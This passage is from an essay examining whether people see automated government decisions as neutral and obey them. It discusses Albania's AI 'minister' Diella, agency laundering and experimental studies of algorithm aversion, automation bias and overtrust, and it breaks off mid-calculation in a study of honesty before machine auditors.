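The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) offers one explanation of why people trust numbers that contain so many choices. Porter argues that much of the pressure to quantify came from politics, whereas a common view is that numbers proved themselves in the natural sciences and then spread to government. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials whose judgement outsiders distrust adopt rules that look impersonal, because they can defend a calculation more easily than an opinion.

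His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps' figures, and it responded by making its methods of calculation stricter and more uniform. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a secure and respected elite and kept more freedom to use their own judgement. In Victorian Britain, leading actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an actuary's judgement.

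On Porter's account, relying on strict rules can be a sign of weak authority. The rules restrained the American engineers, who could no longer approve a dam simply because they favoured it. But someone still had to decide which benefits to count and what each was worth.

Porter's historical cases are better at explaining why officials adopt numbers than at showing how the public responds. Experiments on how people perceive machine decisions test that response more directly. Still, his account suggests that governments will be most tempted to present a machine as neutral where people trust officials least.

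### Albania's AI minister

Albania fits that description. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as a minister who would make public tenders (competitions between firms for government contracts) completely free of corruption. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes Rama's reasons, including that Diella has "no personal interests" and no cousins. He has often called Albania a country of cousins, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). In a video shown to parliament, the avatar's script made the same point about relatives and friends.

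These are claims of impartiality. They leave open how much a tender should favour a low price over good quality, or a small local firm over a large foreign one.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (El País Uruguay, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

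Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The president's decrees appointing Rama and his cabinet instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the case failed largely on procedural grounds. The court held that the provisions concerned one named office-holder and set no general rule it could review. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the president's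 powers.

However, the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It also said that technology cannot create, extend or transfer public powers, and that institutions using AI must keep it under human supervision and be able to suspend it. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

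In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government for €1 million. She says she licensed her face and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year, and that nobody told her the avatar would become a minister (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government rejects the claim.

### What Diella has done in procurement

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded or even scored a tender. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

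The system that eventually handles tenders may not be Diella. When Brojka (2026) wrote *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* for the civil society group European Movement Albania, she understood that AKSHI would buy a different one. She calls the prime minister's announcements political communication that borders on public relations.

24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message from Diella on 17 November 2026. Under this model, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather paperwork for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella,"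 "Gjoni" is created* reports him saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand.

These are plans, and Diella is not yet an automated governing system. Rama promised incorruptible tenders before the software had handled one. His November promise is still better than the original, because a bidder who can check the pages doesn't have to take the machine's neutrality on trust.

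### The inquiry into AKSHI

A program has no relatives to favour, but it can still work for people who do. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people in a case about the agency AKSHI. Tirana Times' *Case Involving Critical State Infrastructure Adds to Albania's Growing High Level Corruption* (2025) reported that the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest.

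Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some paid in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies but had not yet indicted any of them, and the investigation was continuing.

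The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) found no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for wrongdoing. Even so, the case weakens the inference that a disinterested program makes disinterested decisions, because whoever runs the system could alter its data or settings.

Outside supervision might reduce that risk, but Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) found that the prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI supervised the system, and that no parliamentary body was responsible for it. The article proposes a law that would require the government to publish the values built into such systems and the weight given to each. People could then argue about those values, though the systems still wouldn't be value-neutral.

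### Agency laundering

Suppose Eva asks the welfare office why she got no grant, and a clerk tells her that the computer ranked her last of the four applicants. The answer is true if the office's goal was to prevent as many evictions as possible. But it leads her to complain about the computer, when a manager chose the goal that put her last.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases in which a person responsible for an outcome hands part of the work to a technology or process, then lets it obscure that responsibility. The person often does this by crediting the technology or process with qualities such as neutrality. Others then find it harder to demand an account when things go wrong. Examples in the philosophers' 2019 article include Uber's app for drivers and software that rates schoolteachers.

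They distinguish laundering from a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly take the blame. In laundering, someone is to blame, but the people harmed can't easily see who. Using software doesn't by itself make an official guilty of laundering. For example, a manager isn't guilty of it if they tell Eva which goal the office chose and defend that choice.

Albania's opposition raised a similar worry when it asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Rama answered such concerns by saying the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. The Constitutional Court has since said more firmly that responsibility for anything done through an AI system always stays with the public body or official who holds the legal power, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën",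 Kushtetuesja* (2026).

That principle leaves no responsibility gap in law, but it doesn't prevent laundering, because a losing bidder still has to find out which official to hold to account. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages of a tender, but Brojka notes that the amendments don't specify which institution is liable when something goes wrong. Diella is not known to have made any decisions, so the charge of laundering is so far a warning about how officials could use it.

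### A published rule or a bribable official

Officials would not necessarily do better without the software, because a rule that contains a disputed choice can still be less arbitrary than an official who sells contracts. Brojka reports that Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases. The political case for Diella is that standard procedures leave less room for patronage and personal discretion, as MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* explains.

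Suppose two firms, North and South, bid to build a road. North scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and South scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 70 per cent of the total, North wins by 81 to 74.5. If price and quality count equally, South wins by 77.5 to 75. The choice of weights decides who wins the contract, and no calculation can show which weights are right.

But if the government publishes the weights before anyone bids, an official can't change them after seeing which bidder needs help, and North can recalculate the scores if it loses. North has much less to check if an official simply declares its quality "not sufficient". Brojka interviewed a procurement expert who favours replacing such verbal judgements with numerical ones. A bribed official could still inflate South's quality mark, so the evidence behind each mark has to be open too.

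This argument is stronger for a plain formula than for AI. Brojka warns that a system trained on past tenders with hidden corruption would keep favouring the firms that used to win through bribes, and would make their success look legitimate. The system could do this consistently and with no interest of its own, and a losing bidder could not redo its calculation by hand. Albania's electronic procurement system of the mid-2000s, which involved no AI minister, also won praise for making contracts more transparent.

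Even a perfect formula with published weights protects only the scoring. It cannot stop someone from threatening people who challenge a tender. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

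## Whether people see machine decisions as neutral

When Edi Rama pointed out that Diella has no cousins, he was counting on Albanians to see a machine as more impartial than an official. The argument's third premise is that people in general see machines this way. Researchers usually test this by describing the same decision to two groups, telling one that a human made it and the other that a machine did, and asking both how fair it was.

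Studies have found both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a judgement from a machine that one would accept from a human, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite. Neither is quite the same as a belief about neutrality, because someone can think a machine is impartial and still not want it to decide their case.

### Impartial but unwanted

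In a 2022 online experiment, 119 people imagined applying to two companies, one where an experienced manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI program did. On average, they rated the AI as more impartial, with a score of 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 77 per cent wanted the human to decide about them, and participants on average thought they had a better chance of getting the job if a human decided. One participant complained that a machine would not take their charm into account.

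In a follow-up, 369 people chose between a human with known biases and an AI program that ignored things like age and gender. The human was chosen by 63 per cent of people when the bias would help them, 19 per cent when it would hurt them, and 37 per cent when they didn't know which way it would go. Most seem to have wanted impartiality as protection, and to have given it up when favouritism suited them.

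A machine's impartiality should therefore appeal most to people who expect officials to treat them badly. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) cites an experiment by Miller and Keiser that is consistent with this. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force employed few Black officers.

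### Choosing an algorithm, then marking it down

Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found the opposite preference in *Ruled by robots*. Their participants, nearly all students, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task that took effort and a puzzle that took talent. The researchers then paired them, and each player chose whether a person or an algorithm should divide the pair's tokens. The person was a stranger with no stake in the result, told only to be fair. The algorithm copied the views of 506 people surveyed earlier. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 per cent of those people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 per cent.

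Players chose the algorithm over the human in about 64 per cent of 1,152 choices. If they preferred it because it was impartial, they should have chosen it more often when the human had a chance to be biased. To create that chance, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone pick a favourite from two paintings, and in one version of the game they told everyone, including the human decider, who had picked which. Even such a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. The algorithm's share was 63.3 per cent when the picks stayed secret and 63.9 per cent when they were revealed.

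This counts against impartiality as the reason, though the threat to impartiality was mild, since liking the same painting is a much weaker tie than being related. The algorithm also drew on several hundred people's views, while the human decider was one unknown person. Some players may have preferred the algorithm more because it reflected many people's views than because it was a machine.

Afterwards the players rated the fairness of the results on a seven-point scale. They judged human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than machine decisions, after allowing for what each player had gained or lost. Losing tokens lowered the rating by 0.9 points, and a decision that followed no recognisable principle lowered it by 1.4. One such decision would be to split what one player had earned by effort but let the other keep everything from a lucky coin toss. Players did not much mind a principle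 they disagreed with, as long as the decider applied it consistently.

The algorithm settled each kind of token separately, so 13 per cent of its decisions were inconsistent in this sense, compared with 3 per cent of the humans'. A fixed scoring rule would avoid this problem, but a self-adjusting one might not.

### Public decisions with more or less human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans to read about three kinds of decisions that governments make: sending police patrols where violent crime seemed likely, giving school places to applicants likely to graduate, and settling refugees where they were likely to find work. Each participant saw one of four arrangements and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

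| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who sees the algorithm's prediction and always does their own analysis too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually just relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the algorithm alone as least fair, again a quarter of a point below a human alone. The gap is small, about a sixth of the typical spread in people's answers, and even the lowest average is above the midpoint of 4. Participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as a human, and their views on accuracy did not explain why they found it less fair. So a government probably could not close the gap just by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes.

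A government might close most of the gap between how people rate automated and human decisions by adding an official to the process. An official who usually relies on the algorithm was rated about as well as a human deciding alone, and significantly better than the algorithm on its own. But such an official may add little real scrutiny, especially given automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. A field experiment with 70,000 job applicants also suggests that people are comfortable with machines when a human makes the final decision. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose an AI voice agent over a human recruiter, but human recruiters still decided whom to hire.

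Giving reasons helps too. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Some participants saw only the decision, while the others also read one of four explanations: that it followed the "applicable regulations", what the general criteria were, how the criteria applied to this person, or what would have had to be different for the answer to change.

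People again rated the human decisions fairer overall. Giving reasons specific to the individual case raised the ratings of both humans and machines, but it raised the machines' ratings more and in some cases effectively closed the gap. Giving general criteria had a smaller effect. People may therefore object to machine decisions partly because they get an answer that could have gone to anybody. This fits Tyler and Mentovich's view that people want an explanation as well as neutrality.

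### The same mistake from a model and from an analyst

Participants in those two studies never found out whether a decision was right. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. About half the participants believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest believed a statistical model had.

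Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all for people who were predicted to default but repaid. In one version these were two men and two women, and in the other all four were women.

By the end, participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (Cohen's *d* = −0.33), although both made identical predictions. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Participants were also less willing to have their own bank use the model (*d* = −0.53).

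The model and the analyst got similar ratings until the first mistake. If that mistake came from the version biased against women, the model's fairness rating fell 0.43 more than the analyst's. In the unbiased version, the difference was not statistically significant, though with fewer than 50 people in a typical group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest one. A biased analyst ended up with about the same ratings as an unbiased model. Two people who had watched the analyst reject every creditworthy woman described the analyst as fair.

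Mok and colleagues suggest that people may expect humans to make biased mistakes. If so, people judged the model harshly partly because they expected a machine to be neutral, as the third premise holds, and were more disappointed when it wasn't. An authority that advertises its software as neutral would then make the public reaction to its first scandal worse.

Public authorities also do not seem to escape blame by using software. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants did not hold public bodies to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did.

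### Bad news about oneself

*For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people and provides the evidence most favourable to the premise that people see machine decisions as neutral. When a decision went against them, participants thought it fairer and reacted less negatively if it came from AI rather than a human, because the AI seemed unemotional. It is harder to suspect a program than a manager of turning someone down out of dislike.

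This matters to a government because people readily accept decisions in their favour, but it also needs those who lose out to accept decisions without protest. The same pattern may also appear in Chugunova and Luhan's data. The human's advantage in the ratings came from players who kept or gained tokens. It disappeared among those who lost tokens, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

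People are more forgiving of a machine here and less forgiving in the loan experiment, which may be because the loan participants were bystanders who knew which predictions were wrong. A person who is refused usually has no such feedback and has to guess whether the refusal was deserved, so an impersonal refusal may be easier to accept. This advantage shrank when the researchers reminded participants that AI can be biased.

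### What the pooled studies add

Reviews that combine many studies find that people, on average, prefer human decisions to automated ones. *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2023) pooled 21 business and management studies with 7,818 participants. People saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and more threatening than human ones. The results varied between cultures, but not with participants' average age or the share who were women.

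*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) analyses 440 effect sizes from 76,142 consumers and finds an average of −0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of an AI would be higher than about 42 per cent of the ratings of a human, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The review also argues that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

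An average like this hides cases in which people prefer the machine. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, tries to identify them. It draws on 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works. It concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task calls for attention to the individual. If either condition isn't met, they prefer the human.

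The review's supplement repeats the analysis in several ways. Positive numbers in this table mean that people preferred AI:

| How capable AI seems | Need for individual attention | Split at the median ratings | Without eight outliers | Better-quality studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
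| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

The pattern holds up well across the three columns, but it is only a tendency. In the first row, the range likely to contain the result of a new study runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some studies would find aversion even there. Qin, Lu and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much logic or emotion they involved, but this did not predict when people would prefer AI. The popular idea that people trust machines with calculations and humans with feelings is therefore a poor guide to their preferences.

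Individual attention is the harder condition for a government to meet. MIT Sloan's examples of tasks for which people prefer AI include predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age, which don't involve anyone's personal circumstances. A welfare application can, as it did for Eva, whose disabled brother had no box on the form. Traffic fines are closer to the sales and painting examples. In a study by Nagtegaal that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe, public employees thought algorithms were fairer than humans for simple decisions but less fair for complex ones that are hard to quantify.

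The condition about capability may now be easier to meet. The studies in the supplement's list all date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Software that can ask Eva about her brother might also seem less likely to overlook individual circumstances than the programs those participants had in mind.

### Thinking about human bias first

People's views of a machine also depend on what they compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a 2026 study by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues, who surveyed 11,000 people in eight European countries about applying for a public-sector job. Respondents said how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from an AI system. Half answered about the humans first, and the other half about the AI first.

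According to the university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, survey respondents worried less about discrimination by AI if they had just thought about human recruiters, and more about discrimination by humans if they had just thought about AI. Both shifts make AI look better relative to humans. The university reports their direction but not their size, and an effect of question order may not last much longer than the survey.

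Still, the respondents learned nothing about any particular AI system, so what they did learn could not justify a better opinion of one. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could dwell on the failings of human officials instead of showing that their own system is fair. Rama's line about cousins is an example.

### Government AI and chatbots

Two large surveys from 2025 seem to disagree about how much people trust machines. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of people in its member countries were confident that government AI would treat the population fairly and without bias. The other survey, by the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs online discussions about AI, asked people whom they trusted to act in their best interests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected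 leaders* reports that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot and 28 per cent trusted elected officials.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* uses these two separate shares to claim that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than their representatives. That doesn't follow, since someone may trust both and still trust the representative more. The figure for chatbots also varies. It averaged 50 per cent over three rounds in 2025, according to the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*.

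The bigger difference is that the questions measure different kinds of trust. Trusting a chatbot to act in my best interests is closer to trusting a friend or a lawyer than to believing it is neutral. A neutral benefits system has to weigh my claim against everyone else's and will sometimes refuse me. People also choose their chatbot and can ignore its advice, but they don't choose the software that assesses their taxes. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison with elected officials "apples-to-oranges" because chatbots have become companions and cheerleaders.

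In a question more like the OECD's, the project asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Depending on the report, 37 or 38 per cent agreed, close to the OECD's 35 per cent. Comparing these similar questions removes most of the apparent conflict between the two sources.

The samples also differ. The OECD averages the results of national surveys in its member countries. The project recruited about 1,000 people per round from around 70 countries for online sessions, and 43 per cent of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a week. People so used to chatbots probably trust them more than the general public does. The OECD finds that people who know more about AI are more optimistic about the government's use of it.

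Trust also depends on who runs the machine. In the project's data, 55 per cent trusted chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. The OECD's question names government agencies, which may prompt people to judge the agency along with the tool. People who trust public institutions are more hopeful about government AI. In a British poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and did not want the public sector to use it (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

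The other 65 per cent in the OECD survey do not necessarily expect unfair treatment. The survey counted answers from 6 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 as confident. Up to a quarter of people chose the midpoint or said they didn't know, which leaves around 40 per cent who lacked confidence. The question also did not ask about human officials, so some of the doubters may expect even less fairness from officials. Still, people were more confident that AI would improve services (43 per cent) or cut costs (42 per cent) than that it would be fair.

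### When the premise holds

The third premise is most plausible for decisions such as speed-camera fines in a town where drivers suspect the police of taking bribes. Drivers there compare the camera with a biased officer. They probably think it measures speed better than an officer does, and few expect a chance to explain why they were hurrying. Those who are fined can't blame an officer's dislike of them. The premise is least plausible for decisions such as disability benefit claims, where claimants think their circumstances need individual attention, especially after newspapers have reported that the system wrongly refused one group of people.

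An authority can change some of these conditions without making its software more neutral. It can talk about corrupt officials or keep an employee who approves whatever the program recommends. It can also give people reasons specific to their case, which at least lets them check whether the facts are right.

Even in the speeding example, people would be seeing the machine as consistent and impartial. Few of these studies asked whether people also think a machine's goals are free of disputed values. The authority may not need them to think so. Chugunova and Luhan's players accepted principles of fairness they did not share, as long as the human or algorithm deciding applied one of them consistently. The players were dividing small sums in a game, and people might be less tolerant if they lost their home because of a principle they rejected.

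## From trusting a machine to doing what it says

The argument's fourth premise is that people obey decisions more, and contest them less, when they see them as neutral. Opinions about fairness can't establish the claim about obedience, which concerns what people do. For example, a driver can believe that a speed camera is fairer than a police officer and still drive too fast.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance and compliance are behaviours. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance means using a machine's output, as a driver does when taking the route a satnav suggests. Compliance means doing what a demand requires, such as paying a fine.

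Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance on a machine but doesn't completely determine it. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the intention may or may not lead to action. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may have no time to switch it on, and an overworked clerk may accept a program's answer without much trust in it.

Compliance is even further from trust. People follow a satnav because they expect it to get them where they want to go, but paying a fine from a traffic camera only saves a driver from a bigger one. She may pay even if she thinks the camera is faulty, or refuse even if she knows it is accurate. So experiments on whether people take a machine's advice can't show whether they would obey its demands.

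### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See say people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, and they call this match calibration. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a machine too little may reject a useful one, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers.

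Suppose a program that checks benefit claims is right 95 per cent of the time for people with one employer but only 60 per cent of the time for people with several. A caseworker who accepts every result trusts the program too much when a claimant has several employers, and one who rechecks every result wastes time on claimants with one. To calibrate their trust well, caseworkers need to know which kinds of claims the program is less accurate on.

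A government that only wants obedience has less interest in helping people match their trust to the system's accuracy, because many more claimants with several employers would appeal if they knew about the 60 per cent figure.

### The robot in the smoke

The best-known demonstration of overtrust is an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and half of them saw it perform badly on the way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) explains that the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot when it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building,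 although they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the safe route they had used to enter. The researchers suspect the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

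The experiment had no human guide giving equally bad directions, so it can't show that people followed the robot because it was a machine. Later work also makes the result look less general. Nayyar et al. (2020) report that people tend to follow a crowd rather than a robot when the two disagree. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes another team's test, in which a robot influenced only about 12 per cent of evacuees. Wagner, who wrote that paper and worked on the 2016 experiment, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency. People in a smoky building also want to get out, so those who followed the robot were relying on its advice, not obeying an unwelcome demand.

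### Officials with a score in front of them

Reliance on an automated governing system matters mainly among officials, because when an official always follows a program's advice, that advice becomes the decision. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people making official decisions show automation bias.

In three studies in the Netherlands, participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Participants in the first two studies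 were ordinary citizens, who can serve on Dutch school boards, and those in the third were civil servants.

| Participants | Followed the lowest score when it came from an algorithm | Followed it when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants alike, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less. This is good evidence against special deference to machines in this kind of decision. But participants were not necessarily right to ignore the score, since Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had told them it was 95 per cent accurate. By Lee and See's standard, some of them may have trusted it too little.

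The civil servants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials who checked the flagged files by hand had wrongly accused families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used them, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small enough to be due to chance (6.9 against 8.8 per cent). The scandal may therefore have made officials more wary, though there was no earlier survey of civil servants to compare with.

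Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third studies, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for half the participants. Citizens of Dutch descent followed the score 12.3 per cent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The evidence for this gap is borderline, and there was no sign that an algorithm widened it. If anything, the gap was larger when the score came from consultants.

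The pattern reversed among civil servants, of whom 5 per cent followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent followed it against the one with the Dutch name. They may have learned from the scandal or wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey by a panel linked to the government.

Court records suggest that selective adherence also occurs outside surveys. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years as judges followed the scores less often.

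The school-board task was a single decision with no time pressure. A caseworker with a long queue of files has more reason to accept whatever the screen shows. Most of the earlier evidence for automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people use dependable machines every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they get used to such tools.

### Advice to people who are unsure

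The school-board members could compare the score with a written evaluation. Often people have only their own doubts, which a machine's answer can easily override. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

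In the third experiment, with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

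With these payments, answering makes sense only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. People who could consult the AI were right 17 per cent of the time and lost more than 6 cents a question on average, so they would have done better to decline every question. The payments made them a little more careful, and they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was just as strong.

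Participants did not know that the advice was bad, and few had any information that contradicted the AI. No group received equally wrong answers from a person, and a confident stranger might have misled participants as much. The result is therefore weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It does suggest how a wrong official record could go unquestioned. A claimant who can't remember what she earned two years ago may accept the figure in a letter and even become sure of it. But accepting a claim about the facts is different from obeying a rule she thinks is foolish.

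### An AI that gives reasons

Moral questions are a harder test, because people hold views about them and can't look up the answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard someone else's answers, which on 12 of the dilemmas went against what most people consider right.

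One group got the answers from six actors posing as participants on a video call. A second group got them from a synthetic voice that participants believed was an AI. For a third, the same kind of voice added a sentence or two of justification, for example that an option would minimise harm. In fact, a researcher was playing recordings of the "AI".

On a scale where lower numbers mean more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but the AI that gave only answers clearly had less influence than either. In interviews, people who had heard only its answers called it soulless or said it needed more training.

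The justifications may have persuaded participants regardless of who gave them. No group heard a human offer the same justifications, so the experiment can't show that an argument is more persuasive when it comes from a machine. Venerina and colleagues also explain their measure poorly. They describe it as distance from answers derived from the control group, yet they count a small distance as conformity to advice that contradicted that group.

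Comparing each answer participants gave aloud with the one they wrote down privately produced a clearer result. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones. The figure was 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent with the AI that didn't. Many people went along with the human group in public without agreeing with it, while those who followed the AI seem to have believed its answers. Venerina and colleagues infer that an AI's reasons could change attitudes more deeply than social pressure does.

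One participant explained why the AI alone had not swayed him: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." An automated governing system can impose consequences on people, so studies in which an AI only gives advice leave out the pressure people would feel under such a system.

### Honesty before a machine auditor

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) put 170 German students in a position more like that of a taxpayer who might be audited. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student per session won €15 times the number they had reported. Unknown to the students, almost every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

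An honest student with a 2 stood to win €30. Reporting a 6 raised the prize to €90 but carried a 60 per cent chance of a check, and a student whose lie came to light had a two-in-three chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. The overall chance of a penalty was therefore 40 per cent, and the lie was worth

0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60

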